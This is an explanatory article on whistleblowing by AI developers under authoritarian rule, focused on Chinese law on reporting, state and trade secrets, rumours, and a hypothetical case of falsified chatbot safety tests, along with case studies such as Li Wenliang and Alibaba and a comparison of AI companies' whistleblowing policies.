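# Whistleblowing by AI developers under authoritarian rule

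## Whistleblowing, and what authoritarian rule changes

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a current or former insider, of wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who might act on it. An AI engineer, for example, may learn that a model failed a safety test before its release, or that the real customer for a piece of software is a police force. In a country with independent courts and a free press, several institutions help protect that engineer from retaliation by the employer. Under authoritarian rule, these institutions are weak or missing, or they answer to the people the engineer would accuse. Few documented cases from authoritarian countries concern the laboratories that train the most capable models; most come from the related fields of surveillance, censorship and software for state agencies.

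### Whistleblowers, leakers and spies

Most researchers start from the definition in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which describes whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. In this account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, unlike a manager who can cancel an unsafe release. The words "immoral" and "illegitimate" are important in an authoritarian state, because a system for tracking dissidents may break no local law. *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by Kumar and Santoro, also counts conduct that poses only a potential danger to the public. That suits AI, where much of what worries developers has not happened yet.

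A leak is a release of internal material, and its source may be an insider or a hacker who never worked there. Only some leaks are therefore whistleblowing, and when the source is unknown there may be no way to tell which ones are. Resigning in protest differs from both leaking and whistleblowing. Near and Miceli borrow a distinction between "voice" and "exit", under which a researcher who quits and says nothing has chosen exit, and the public learns nothing from it.

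Whistleblowing is harder to distinguish from spying, because the difference lies in purpose. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that spies and traitors try to undermine the institutions a state needs to protect itself, while whistleblowers expose how the state uses its power so that the public can question it. A prosecutor can always dispute a whistleblower's purpose. According to AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, the usual accusations against whistleblowers are espionage and self-interest.

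Delmas also thinks the moral burden shifts with the regime. In a democracy, someone who breaks state secrecy overrides a decision that citizens made together, and needs a special justification. Undemocratic states have a weak claim to that deference, if any. Her example is the artist Ai Weiwei, who compiled and published a list of the children who died in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake after the Chinese government had failed to record the dead. She finds nothing presumptively wrong in what he did, and calls it very dangerous. Police assaulted him shortly afterwards. (He was an outsider, so he falls under her broad definition and outside Near and Miceli's.)

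A source has confidentiality when the recipient knows who they are and promises not to tell, and anonymity when nobody knows, including the recipient. Newspapers use "anonymous source" for both, but police can get a name from a journalist only if the journalist knows it.

Neither kind of protection removes the suspect pool, which is the set of people an investigator thinks could have made the disclosure. If only five people opened a document, the investigator has five suspects, whatever the recipient promised. *Anonymous Sources*, a case collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, includes an example from February 2026. OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, then fed it news articles to find out which employees had had access to the leaked information.

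### What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Anyone can probe a model once it is public, but outsiders mostly cannot see what happened before release or what customers do with the model afterwards. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article whose text goes back to the late 2010s, Katyal (2026) blames this largely on trade secrecy, because companies own their algorithms and can resist scrutiny of them. The people affected may not know that they have anything to ask about. Katyal cites a discrimination complaint over Facebook job advertisements that employers aimed only at men. The lawyer had trouble finding plaintiffs because women could not know which advertisements they had never seen.

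The AIWI collection illustrates what insiders can add. It covers sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which unnamed people inside or close to AI companies spoke, mostly to the press. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days, and that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one it released. Engineers at Meta said the company had submitted a specially optimised variant of its Llama 4 model to public benchmarks. A Meta employee disclosed a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document and revised it.

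Another case concerned a government's use of AI. Reuters spoke to nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and its story included an account that DOGE was using xAI's chatbot Grok to scan federal workers' communications for hostility to Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had reportedly been warned about this, but the agency denied it.

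An engineer at a Chinese or Russian developer would presumably have the same kinds of knowledge, but all sixteen cases concern American firms.

### What happens to people who speak up

Numbers on whistleblowers are scarce. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 cases from 1970 onwards from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. They filled in up to 58 data fields for each case using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy.

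At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have acted at least partly on moral grounds, though a third or more also bore a grudge, and money played some part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Disclosure damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. (The lower figure in each range counts only confirmed cases, and the upper one adds those where the record is unclear.)

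Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity. As Beri and Baker say, that figure probably reflects who gets onto the lists more than how many whistleblowers seek anonymity, because named whistleblowers make better stories and are more likely to become famous. AIWI found more unnamed cases in a single year than named ones in almost a decade. The four cases also include both kinds of protection. Reporters at *The New York Times* knew who Thomas Tamm was but withheld his name, which is confidentiality, while the source of the Panama Papers kept their own identity hidden. Investigators identified the other two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner.

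These findings may not apply to authoritarian states, since 73% of the sample is American. One case involves an authoritarian government, that of Sudan, and the whistleblower, Mukesh Kapila of the United Nations, was among those who received death threats, but a rate can't be estimated from one case. The sample also includes only disclosures that reached the public. Where the state censors the press, failed disclosures and punishments may leave no public trace, so the retaliation figure is likely too low for such countries, by an unknown amount.

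The findings about insiders and motives probably apply better under authoritarian rule. Access to evidence depends more on a person's job than on the system of government, although 90% looks high even for the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, puts the insider share among its own whistleblowers at 62%. An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the top motives.

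The biggest difference under authoritarian rule may be what deters people from reporting. In at least 40% of the 30 cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% named the chance that reporting would do some good as one of the two factors that mattered most to them, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. If people elsewhere rank these factors in the same order, an authoritarian government can deter most disclosures without punishing anybody, so long as people believe that reporting will achieve nothing.

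### Which states are authoritarian

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two kinds of autocracy. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but the vote is not fair enough or those freedoms are too limited. China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are closed autocracies, and Russia, Türkiye, Singapore and India are electoral ones.

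By this count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74% of its people lived in the autocracies. Because of measurement error near the boundary between the two, the number of autocracies could be between 84 and 105.

Whether a country is labelled an autocracy or a democracy is a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances. The distinction is based on elections and freedom of expression and association. V-Dem uses constraints by courts at a higher level of the scale, to separate liberal democracies from electoral ones. Russia and Singapore share a category, but an engineer with a complaint against a private employer would probably not face the same prospects in both. A democratic label doesn't guarantee much protection either. *Democracy’s Tripwire*, a comparison of whistleblower politics in Europe and the United States, starts from the premise that exposing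 powerful people is dangerous even where the regime protects free expression.

### The options, and who protects each one

A worker who has found something wrong can stay silent, refuse the work, report inside the company, report to the state, go to an independent channel, or leave the country and then speak.

Staying silent is the safest choice at the time, but it leaves the worker among the people who built the system. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20–33% of the whistleblowers had taken some part in the wrongdoing. If the facts come out anyway, a democracy has courts to decide on the evidence who was responsible, whereas a court that takes direction from the accused company or ministry can blame junior staff.

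A worker who refuses an assignment risks losing their job, and usually relies on employment law and a union for protection. A union controlled by the ruling party has little reason to defend someone who will not work on the party's project. Refusing also shows the employer that the worker objects, which makes them one of the first suspects in any later disclosure.

The same goes for internal complaints, which is where many people begin. In all six named technology cases that AIWI has written up, the whistleblower tried internal channels first and went outside later, and each time the company changed something. Half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Much of the pressure that an internal complaint puts on managers comes from the possibility that the whistleblower will go outside. In Near and Miceli's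 model, managers are more likely to halt a practice when they expect inaction to have serious consequences. Where whistleblowers can't turn to a regulator, a newspaper or an independent judge, managers risk very little by ignoring a complaint.

A worker who uses a state channel reports to a regulator, an inspectorate or the police. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, for example, that the European Union's AI Act lets people complain about breaches to a market surveillance authority. Such a body protects the worker only if it is independent of the accused. Otherwise, the complaint gives the accused the worker's name and evidence. This happens in democracies too, especially in intelligence work. Delmas describes four whistleblowers at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who used only lawful internal routes. The FBI harassed them,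 and the Justice Department prosecuted one, Thomas Drake.

Workers who use an independent channel, meaning one that neither the employer nor the government controls, usually rely on press freedom for protection. Press freedom protects the publisher better than the source. Delmas points out that it shielded the journalists who published Edward Snowden's files on American surveillance, but not Snowden himself. Where the government censors domestic media, workers have to look for a foreign outlet, and contact with foreigners makes it easier to accuse them of espionage, especially under broad secrecy laws such as China's. Nord and colleagues report that government censorship of the media grew substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025.

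A worker who can leave the country before speaking out escapes the reach of the local police. Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *No Way In or Out*, a study for the monitoring group Freedom House, counted at least 55 governments that restrict movement to punish or control people they see as threats. Governments can stop a departure with travel bans and passport controls, and they can revoke the citizenship of people who have already left or refuse them consular services. Freedom House found that appeals are close to hopeless where the courts are beholden to the authorities, partly because officials impose the restrictions so arbitrarily. It also found that governments use the same controls against dissidents' families, so relatives who stay behind remain exposed.

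### When the state is the regulator, and when it is the wrongdoer

How much authoritarian rule changes for a whistleblower depends largely on whether the government wants the wrongdoing to stop. If a company has faked a safety test or cheated its customers, an authoritarian government may well be willing to punish it. Rulers who censor the press lose a source of bad news, and reports from insiders can partly replace it. The worker then faces fairly familiar threats from a vengeful employer and perhaps from local officials who are friendly with it. But if the government's interests change partway through the case, no institution can hold it to a promise of protection.

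Now suppose the product works as intended, but a developer objects to its purpose because the security services ordered it and use it on dissidents. No domestic authority has both the power and the will to act. The state is the customer, so a report to it would reveal that someone on the contractor's staff objects. The remaining options are to use independent channels, leave or stay silent.

When a government buys a company's AI, the purchase can make whistleblowing there safer in a democracy but riskier under authoritarian rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that American protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that the public-sector rules may sometimes cover a private company's staff when the government buys its AI. In an authoritarian state, the same purchase is more likely to turn the company's files into state secrets.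 Even in the United States, whistleblower statutes excluded intelligence employees and contractors when Delmas wrote.

The distinction applies to each act, so one company can fall on both sides of it. A government may fine a firm for mishandling consumers' data while buying its face recognition software. An engineer several layers down may not know who the end customer is, and so may not know whether the state is involved. If it is, reporting to the state gives the evidence to the wrongdoer. Reporting anonymously reduces the risk to the engineer, but a report detailed enough to investigate is often detailed enough to narrow the list of suspects.

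## Chinese law on reporting wrongdoing and on secrets

China has no single whistleblower law. Two sets of rules, which developed separately, apply to AI workers there. One encourages people to report wrongdoing to the authorities, forbids retaliation and sometimes offers money. The other punishes people who reveal secrets or spread "rumours", most harshly when information goes abroad.

### The right to report

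Article 41 of the constitution lets citizens criticise any state body and report officials who break the law or neglect their duties. It bars retaliation against citizens who do so, and bars them from inventing or distorting facts to frame someone. Under Article 254 of the Criminal Law, an official who abuses their power to retaliate can go to prison for up to two years, or up to seven in serious cases. Neither article gives much protection to an engineer at a private company, where the employer is both the accused and the one most likely to retaliate.

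Laws for particular industries give whistleblowers more protection. The Work Safety Law lets workers report hazards and refuse dangerous orders, and bars employers from cutting their pay or dismissing them for it. Under the Food Safety Law and the Drug Administration Law, regulators must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and employers may not end or change the contract of an employee who reports them.

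Elsewhere the protection is weak. Chinese labour law gives whistleblowers no statutory protection against dismissal, according to *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. The firm's newsletter *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026) cites Article 101 of the Labour Law, which lets the authorities fine an employer for retaliation. Both can be right, because fining an employer doesn't reinstate the worker. The fine is also small, at 2,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $290 to $2,900) under the labour inspection rules, and applies only if the employer ignores an order to put things right. A dismissed engineer might do better with an ordinary claim for unlawful dismissal, because an employer who dismisses someone for serious misconduct has to prove it, according to Chambers' legal guide *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026).

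### Rewards for insiders

China's securities regulator first offered rewards for tips in 2001, according to *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, a survey by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. In 2019 the central government told agencies nationwide to set up whistleblower systems. In 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which polices product quality and competition, and the Ministry of Finance created a scheme that covers many industries and pays up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for reports of major violations. The scheme pays only if the whistleblower names the offender and supplies key evidence, SAMR did not already know the facts, and the case ends in a penalty.

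The Shanghai market regulator sets rewards at 5%, 3% or 1% of the penalty, depending on the evidence and the gravity of the violation, and doubles them for insiders. An insider with full, direct evidence of an especially serious violation could therefore receive 10% of the penalty, up to the cap of 1 million yuan.

In May 2025 the drug regulator, SAMR and the Ministry of Finance extended this scheme with rules for insiders. The National Medical Products Administration's *Notice on Rewarding Internal Whistleblowers* (2025) covers employees of companies that develop, make, sell or use drugs and medical devices, along with temporary staff, business contacts and people who left within the past year. Whistleblowers must report under their real names, and the violation must be serious enough for a criminal case or a heavy administrative penalty, such as closure or the loss of a licence. Regulators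 pay only the first person to report a given lead, and pay nothing to anyone who organised the wrongdoing or was its main perpetrator. They may not reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, and employers may not retaliate through the labour contract. The amounts follow the 2021 scheme, though regulators can pay more when a report concerns deaths or averts a major danger.

The securities rules of 30 December 2025 are more generous to people who want to hide their identity. Zan (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Reward Rules Issued*, for the *China Securities Journal*, that the rules pay 3% of fines and confiscated gains, up from 1%. The cap is 500,000 yuan, or 1 million for insiders and for exceptionally large or nationally important cases. To qualify, a case must now yield at least 1 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains, ten times the old threshold. The smallest eligible case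 therefore pays 30,000 yuan, and an insider reaches the cap at about 33 million yuan in penalties.

Accomplices who played a minor part can claim a reward, but people who withdraw their tips or obstruct the investigation can't. Anonymous whistleblowers qualify if they later supply the information the regulator asks for, which in the draft that Zhong Lun described included their real identity. Whistleblowers therefore have to give up anonymity to collect the reward and rely on confidentiality instead. The rules also forbid employers from ending or changing a contract to block a report, and Zan notes that the regulator will treat retaliation by a listed company as a failure of its internal controls.

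### Do any of these rules cover AI safety?

No reward scheme is specifically for AI safety, but the existing schemes cover some AI products. Chinese regulators treat software that helps diagnose patients as a medical device, so an engineer who reported falsified tests of such software could qualify under the May 2025 notice. The securities rules might apply if a listed company misled investors about the safety of its model. Neither scheme would cover an ordinary chatbot from an unlisted company. SAMR's general scheme might cover false advertising of the chatbot, but the complaint would mainly be about what the company told its customers rather than the danger of the model.

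The laws that do mention AI contain little about the people who build it. The Cybersecurity Law has long let anyone report conduct that endangers network security, and it requires the authorities to keep that person's identity confidential. The 2023 measures on generative AI give users a right to complain to regulators about a service that breaks the rules. Neither offers a reward for reporting or protects an employee from being fired for it.

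The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarises the 14 articles of amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical norms and safety oversight. Inside Privacy, a blog on technology law, notes that the article contains no mechanism for carrying this out. A developer can cite the article as evidence that safety is official policy, but can't bring a claim under it.

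Network operators in China must also report serious cybersecurity incidents under measures in force since 1 November 2025. According to Inside Privacy, after a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of a million people's data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan, the operator must file a preliminary report within four hours, a full report within 72 hours and an analysis within 30 days of resolution. Under the amended law, fines in the worst cases can reach 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual. These measures could help an engineer persuade a manager to report a breach that has already happened. However, a falsified safety test may cause no incident for months, and the duty to report falls on the operator.

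The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, comes closer to AI safety researchers' concerns because it lists loss of human control over AI as a risk. But it is voluntary guidance and gives no enforceable protection to workers who report such a risk.

### State secrets, work secrets and espionage

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force in its revised form since 1 May 2024, requires every citizen and company to keep state secrets. One of its seven categories of state secret is science and technology. Another, state security work and criminal investigation, could cover surveillance software. Information in any of the seven categories can be classified if its release might harm national security or interests.

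Rules from the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (2025) formally limit what agencies can classify. Agencies are supposed to classify as little as possible, working from lists that name each secret matter, its level and who may know it. Under those rules, a private company's test report doesn't become a state secret just because it is embarrassing. But the law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that a Communist Party body directs what counts as secret, and that the law's ambiguity leaves prosecutors a lot of discretion.

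An engineer may also learn only after disclosing information that the authorities regard it as secret. Under Article 53 of the *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (NPC Observer's side-by-side text of the old and new law, 2024), national or provincial secrecy officials decide during a leak investigation whether the material was a state secret and at what level. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao emailed a website in the United States his notes on a propaganda instruction that editors had read out at his newspaper. Secrecy officials certified the instruction as top secret, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

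Besides publication, Article 57 covers illegally copying or storing state secrets, mentioning them in private messages and taking them out of the country without approval. Contractors who handle classified work must sign confidentiality agreements. Under Articles 45 and 46, staff in classified posts need permission to travel abroad, and for a period after leaving their posts they must follow rules on foreign travel and new jobs.

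The 2024 revision added "work secrets" in Article 64. These are matters that a state body produces or obtains in its work that aren't state secrets but would have some adverse effect if released. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the term mainly binds government staff, but concedes that it makes the boundary vaguer. That reading fits the text, and most engineers at private firms probably have little to fear from Article 64 alone. The risk is greater for someone whose company builds software for a ministry, because the ministry may treat specifications and test results as its own work secrets and bind the contractor to protect them.

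The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is even broader. Its definition of espionage includes supplying foreign organisations or individuals with state secrets, intelligence or other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that because the law doesn't define these terms, almost any document could qualify, which creates legal risks for journalists and researchers. The NCSC is an agency of a rival state, but the Chinese text does contain this broad wording. Officials can detain people for up to 15 days for espionage that doesn't amount to a crime. They can also stop citizens from leaving the country if they think the departure would endanger national security.

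### Trade secrets, rumours and "picking quarrels"

Most of what an AI engineer knows is commercial information, so trade secret law may be the more immediate threat. A trade secret is information that is not public, has commercial value and is protected by confidentiality measures. New SAMR rules, in force since 1 June 2026, extend protection to data and algorithms (Mok 2026, *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets*). A company would struggle to argue that a faked result is a valuable secret, but the files that prove it was faked may also contain the training data or describe the model's design.

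Other offences apply where no secret is involved. Police can detain someone for several days, without a trial, for spreading rumours that disturb public order. "Picking quarrels and provoking trouble" began as an offence for street disorder. In 2013 China's highest court and prosecution office extended it to false information online that causes serious public disorder. In December 2020 a Shanghai court sentenced Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer, to four years in prison for this offence after she posted videos from Wuhan during the first COVID-19 outbreak.

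The main criminal penalties for disclosure are these:

| Article of the Criminal Law | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to a recipient abroad | 5–10 years; up to 5 in minor cases; 10 years to life in especially serious ones |
| 398 | Disclosing state secrets, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years; 3–7 in especially serious cases |
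| 219 | Infringing trade secrets, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years; 3–10 in especially serious cases |
| 219-1 | Unlawfully supplying trade secrets to a recipient abroad | Up to 5 years; 5 or more in serious cases |
| 246 | Defaming someone, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years |
| 291-1 | Knowingly spreading false reports of dangers, epidemics or disasters, with serious disorder | Up to 3 years; 3–7 with serious consequences |
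| 293 | Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | Up to 5 years; 5–10 for repeatedly gathering others to do it |

Article 113 also allows the death penalty for supplying state secrets abroad when the harm to the country is exceptionally grave.

### An invented case: falsified safety tests

Suppose an engineer at a private, unlisted AI company in China discovers that colleagues falsified a chatbot's safety tests. The company has used the results in its filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the public launch is two weeks away.

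The engineer first tells a manager. This is lawful, and a confidentiality agreement can't forbid it, but the company largely decides whether anything happens next. Chambers explains that Chinese employers have no general duty to run an internal reporting channel, and that a person who complains has no automatic right to know whether an investigation has begun. Listed companies and firms owned by the central government do have to run a channel. If the company investigates, it can require the engineer to sign a confidentiality undertaking and attend interviews without a lawyer. The manager has some reason to act, since ignoring an allegation may, according to CMS, breach a manager's duty of diligence under the Company Law and lead to personal liability. But that liability is mostly to the company, which may not want to delay the launch.

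Next the engineer writes to the Cyberspace Administration, which is also lawful. Chambers adds that confidentiality agreements may not be used to suppress lawful reporting. The report helps the regulator, which the company has deceived. If officials confirm the falsification, they can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The engineer receives no reward and has no AI-specific protection against dismissal. Officials may not act on a report without documents, but if the engineer copies them, the company may call it theft of trade secrets. The safest course is probably to describe exactly where the original test logs are, so that inspectors can seize them. The engineer would commit a crime by deliberately framing someone, but not by making an honest mistake.

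With two days to go and no reply, the engineer calls a Chinese reporter. According to CMS, no statute specifically forbids employees to disclose wrongdoing to the public, so long as the disclosure doesn't infringe other people's legitimate rights. The company will argue that it infringes its trade secrets, and its executives may allege defamation. The reporter has no legal right to protect a source from the police, and censors can block the story. If the engineer posts the evidence online instead, Article 34 of the State Secrets Law requires the platform to stop the transmission of suspected state secrets, keep records and report them to the authorities. That duty should not arise for a consumer chatbot, but police could still treat the post as a rumour. The engineer's defence in principle is that the post is true, but the police may decide whether it is before anyone has examined the tests.

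Finally, the engineer sends the same files to a foreign reporter. Article 219-1 applies if the files contain trade secrets, and unlike Article 219 it doesn't require serious circumstances for a conviction. If officials also see a link to national security, they may charge the engineer under Article 111 instead. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines "intelligence" as non-public matters that bear on national security and interests. Under it, a missing classification mark is no defence for someone who knew, or should have known, that the material was sensitive. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years under Article 111 for giving an internal Party document to an overseas news site. An appeal court cut the sentence to five.

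If the customer were a police force rather than the public, every step after talking to the manager would be more dangerous. The test results might be state or work secrets, so even involving the Chinese reporter could expose the engineer to charges under Article 398. The manager might also lack clearance to hear all of them.

### Li Wenliang

The best-known example of how China treats an insider's safety warning is a medical one. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a group chat that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS. He asked them to warn their families but not to pass the message on, but screenshots spread. On 3 January 2020 police made him sign a letter that accused him of making untrue statements and seriously disturbing social order. The disease was COVID-19, which is caused by a virus related to the SARS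 virus, so Li was right about the danger although he had misidentified the disease. He caught it and died on 7 February.

The state later partly corrected itself. While Li was still alive, the Supreme People's Court published a commentary arguing that it might have been better if the public had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. In March, national investigators found the police letter improper. Wuhan police withdrew it, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. No court had ordered any of this, and it followed widespread public anger that few whistleblowers can count on.

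The legislature then revised the law on infectious diseases, effective 1 September 2025. The new version rewards people who report outbreaks and exempts people from liability if they report a suspected outbreak that officials later rule out. This exemption matters for safety warnings because someone who waits for certainty will often warn too late. No rule gives AI developers a similar exemption for a sincere warning about a model that later turns out to be safe.

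However, the exemption might not have helped Li, because it covers reports to health authorities and medical institutions, and he had written to his classmates. Doctors now have better protection when they report through state channels, but the government still controls what the public hears about an outbreak.

### Whether state channels are enough

Chinese officials present this arrangement as sufficient. The drug regulator's notice describes insiders as a form of internal supervision that helps the authorities find and control risks early. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, explaining its draft reward rules (2025), praised a whistleblower culture of justice and responsibility. *Plan to raise rewards for violation tips seen as big market boost* (Zhong, 2025), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, quoted analysts who expected the rewards to make markets more honest. Officials treat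 going around the state differently. When the investigators cleared Li, they attacked "hostile forces" for portraying him as an opponent of the system and stressed that he was a Party member. *No Outsiders in Guarding State Secrets* (Ren, 2026), an official essay for National Security Education Day, describes secrecy work as protecting the Party's long-term rule as well as national security.

There is a good argument for reporting to a regulator rather than a newspaper, because a regulator can enter a building, seize records and stop a product. In July 2018 drug inspectors acting on a tip, which Chinese media traced to an employee, found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Regulators halted production and imposed penalties of 9.1 billion yuan. This resembles the hypothetical AI case, in which an insider knows that a private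 company has falsified safety records and deceived the state.

But Changchun Changsheng's history is also a reason not to rely on the regulator alone. Officials found in late 2017 that one of its childhood vaccines was substandard, but they announced a penalty of about 3.4 million yuan only in July 2018, when the rabies vaccine scandal was already public. The case is also weak evidence about what happens when the state is the customer and has its own reasons to suppress a report.

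The regulator that handles a report also controls the reward. Whistleblowers are paid only if the company is penalised, so a regulator that decides not to punish the company also denies them the reward. Under the drug notice, a whistleblower who disputes the amount asks the same agency to reconsider. Securities whistleblowers can look up the procedural status of a tip online, but Zan reports that the agency handling it won't separately tell them what it did. If the agency shelves the tip, they can complain to a higher office or a disciplinary body. Taking the tip to the press would expose them to the laws on trade secrets, state secrets and rumours.

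## Reporting channels and travel limits at Chinese AI companies

Most private companies in China can choose whether to have an internal reporting channel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares AI developers' choices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's summer edition rates nine developers, three of them Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

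### Whistleblowing policies on paper

The institute drew up 29 criteria to compare whistleblowing policies. It took most of them from the European Union's whistleblowing directive, an international standard (ISO 37002) and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. The criteria cover how people can report, what protects them, how the company investigates, how it checks that the system works, and whether the policy deals specifically with AI safety. One criterion is whether staff can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigators. Another is whether the policy protects someone who reports a breach of the company's own AI safety commitments.

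The institute gave each company 0 to 10 points per criterion, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. Where it had no information, it gave 0.

| Company | Country | Average score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | United States | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | United States | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | United States | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
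| xAI | United States | 1.0 | Answers to an earlier survey |
| Alibaba | China | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | France | 0.5 | Company statement that a policy exists |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | China | 0.0 | None found |

The scores measure what companies have written down and shown to outsiders, which can differ a lot from how they treat staff. Meta scores respectably but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

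A company can also raise its score by answering the survey. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and much of Google's score of 5.6 comes from what it told the institute. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return it. DeepSeek may therefore have a policy that only its employees can read. That would be better than no policy, but a company can more easily break a promise that nobody outside has seen.

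xAI and Mistral score almost as badly as the Chinese companies, and neither is based in an authoritarian state, so Chinese politics alone can't explain a low score. Youth may be part of the explanation, since DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all date from 2023. But workers at these companies are not equally exposed. European law protects Mistral's staff whatever the company publishes, and a California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. An engineer at DeepSeek has no comparable statute to rely on.

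Even the best policies have gaps that would matter in a dispute. None of the nine companies earned a point for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. Only Google and OpenAI earned any points for protecting people who go to the media after other channels have failed.

### Why DeepSeek and Z.ai have no known cases

The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or internal leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

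Perhaps there was nothing to report. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees in early 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so few people were in a position to complain. The institute also found no cases at Mistral, even though French newspapers are free to publish them.

However, the record would also be blank if fear kept staff quiet or censors deleted their posts. A report to a regulator might not appear either, because the regulator has no duty to publicise it.

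Silence from a laboratory is stronger evidence of good conduct when serious secrets often come out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a laboratory is hiding something serious. If half of all such secrets became public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 33%. If only one in twenty did, it should lower the estimate to about 49%. China is probably closer to the second case, so the clean records of DeepSeek and Z.ai are very weak evidence of good conduct, though they aren't a sign of misconduct.

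### The Alibaba case

The index lists one case at a Chinese company, a large technology firm that is now a leading AI developer. The 2021 case concerned a sexual assault and was unrelated to AI, but it is a well-documented example of how the company handled an internal complaint.

An employee surnamed Zhou in Alibaba's grocery delivery business accused her manager, surnamed Wang, and a client of assaulting her after a dinner on a work trip to Jinan on 27 July. She said she had complained to supervisors and human resources for two weeks without result, according to *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations* (Liu and Huang, 2021). She also claimed that the company had refused to dismiss Wang in order to "protect her reputation" (TechNode, 2021).

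Zhou then protested in a staff canteen and posted a long account on the company's internal forum, which 250,000 employees could read. Colleagues copied the post to public sites, and a video of the protest drew millions of views.

Alibaba then quickly dismissed Wang, accepted the resignations of two senior executives and publicly reprimanded its head of human resources. The chief executive, Daniel Zhang, called the handling of the complaint a "humiliation". The company also set up a hotline for harassment complaints and a high-level committee for future disputes.

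Later in August, Alibaba dismissed ten employees for making Zhou's post public. Some had shared screenshots after removing watermarks that carried their staff IDs, and it is unclear how the company still identified them. Liu and Huang's sources said Alibaba had little choice because its rules against taking material from the forum were very strict.

In September prosecutors decided that Wang's conduct was not a crime. Police had held him for "forcible indecency", which carries at most 15 days' detention, and Fortune (2021) reported an angry response online. Police findings also appeared to contradict parts of Zhou's account. *Alibaba fires the employee who accused her manager of sexual assault* (Fortune, 2021) reports that the company dismissed her without severance on 25 November for spreading false information. The dismissal letter criticised both the canteen protest and the internal post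 (Yang, 2021, *Alibaba sexual harassment scandal spurs outcry*). Zhou replied that the affair had escalated because the people responsible had failed to act.

Li Yonghe, who had resigned as president of her division, also sued her for damaging his reputation and denied that he had ignored her complaint. He asked for a written apology to be displayed on a national website for 15 days. A Hangzhou court accepted the suit, according to Global Times' *Alibaba employee who claimed to be sexually assaulted is sued* (2021), but no outlet seems to have reported how it ended.

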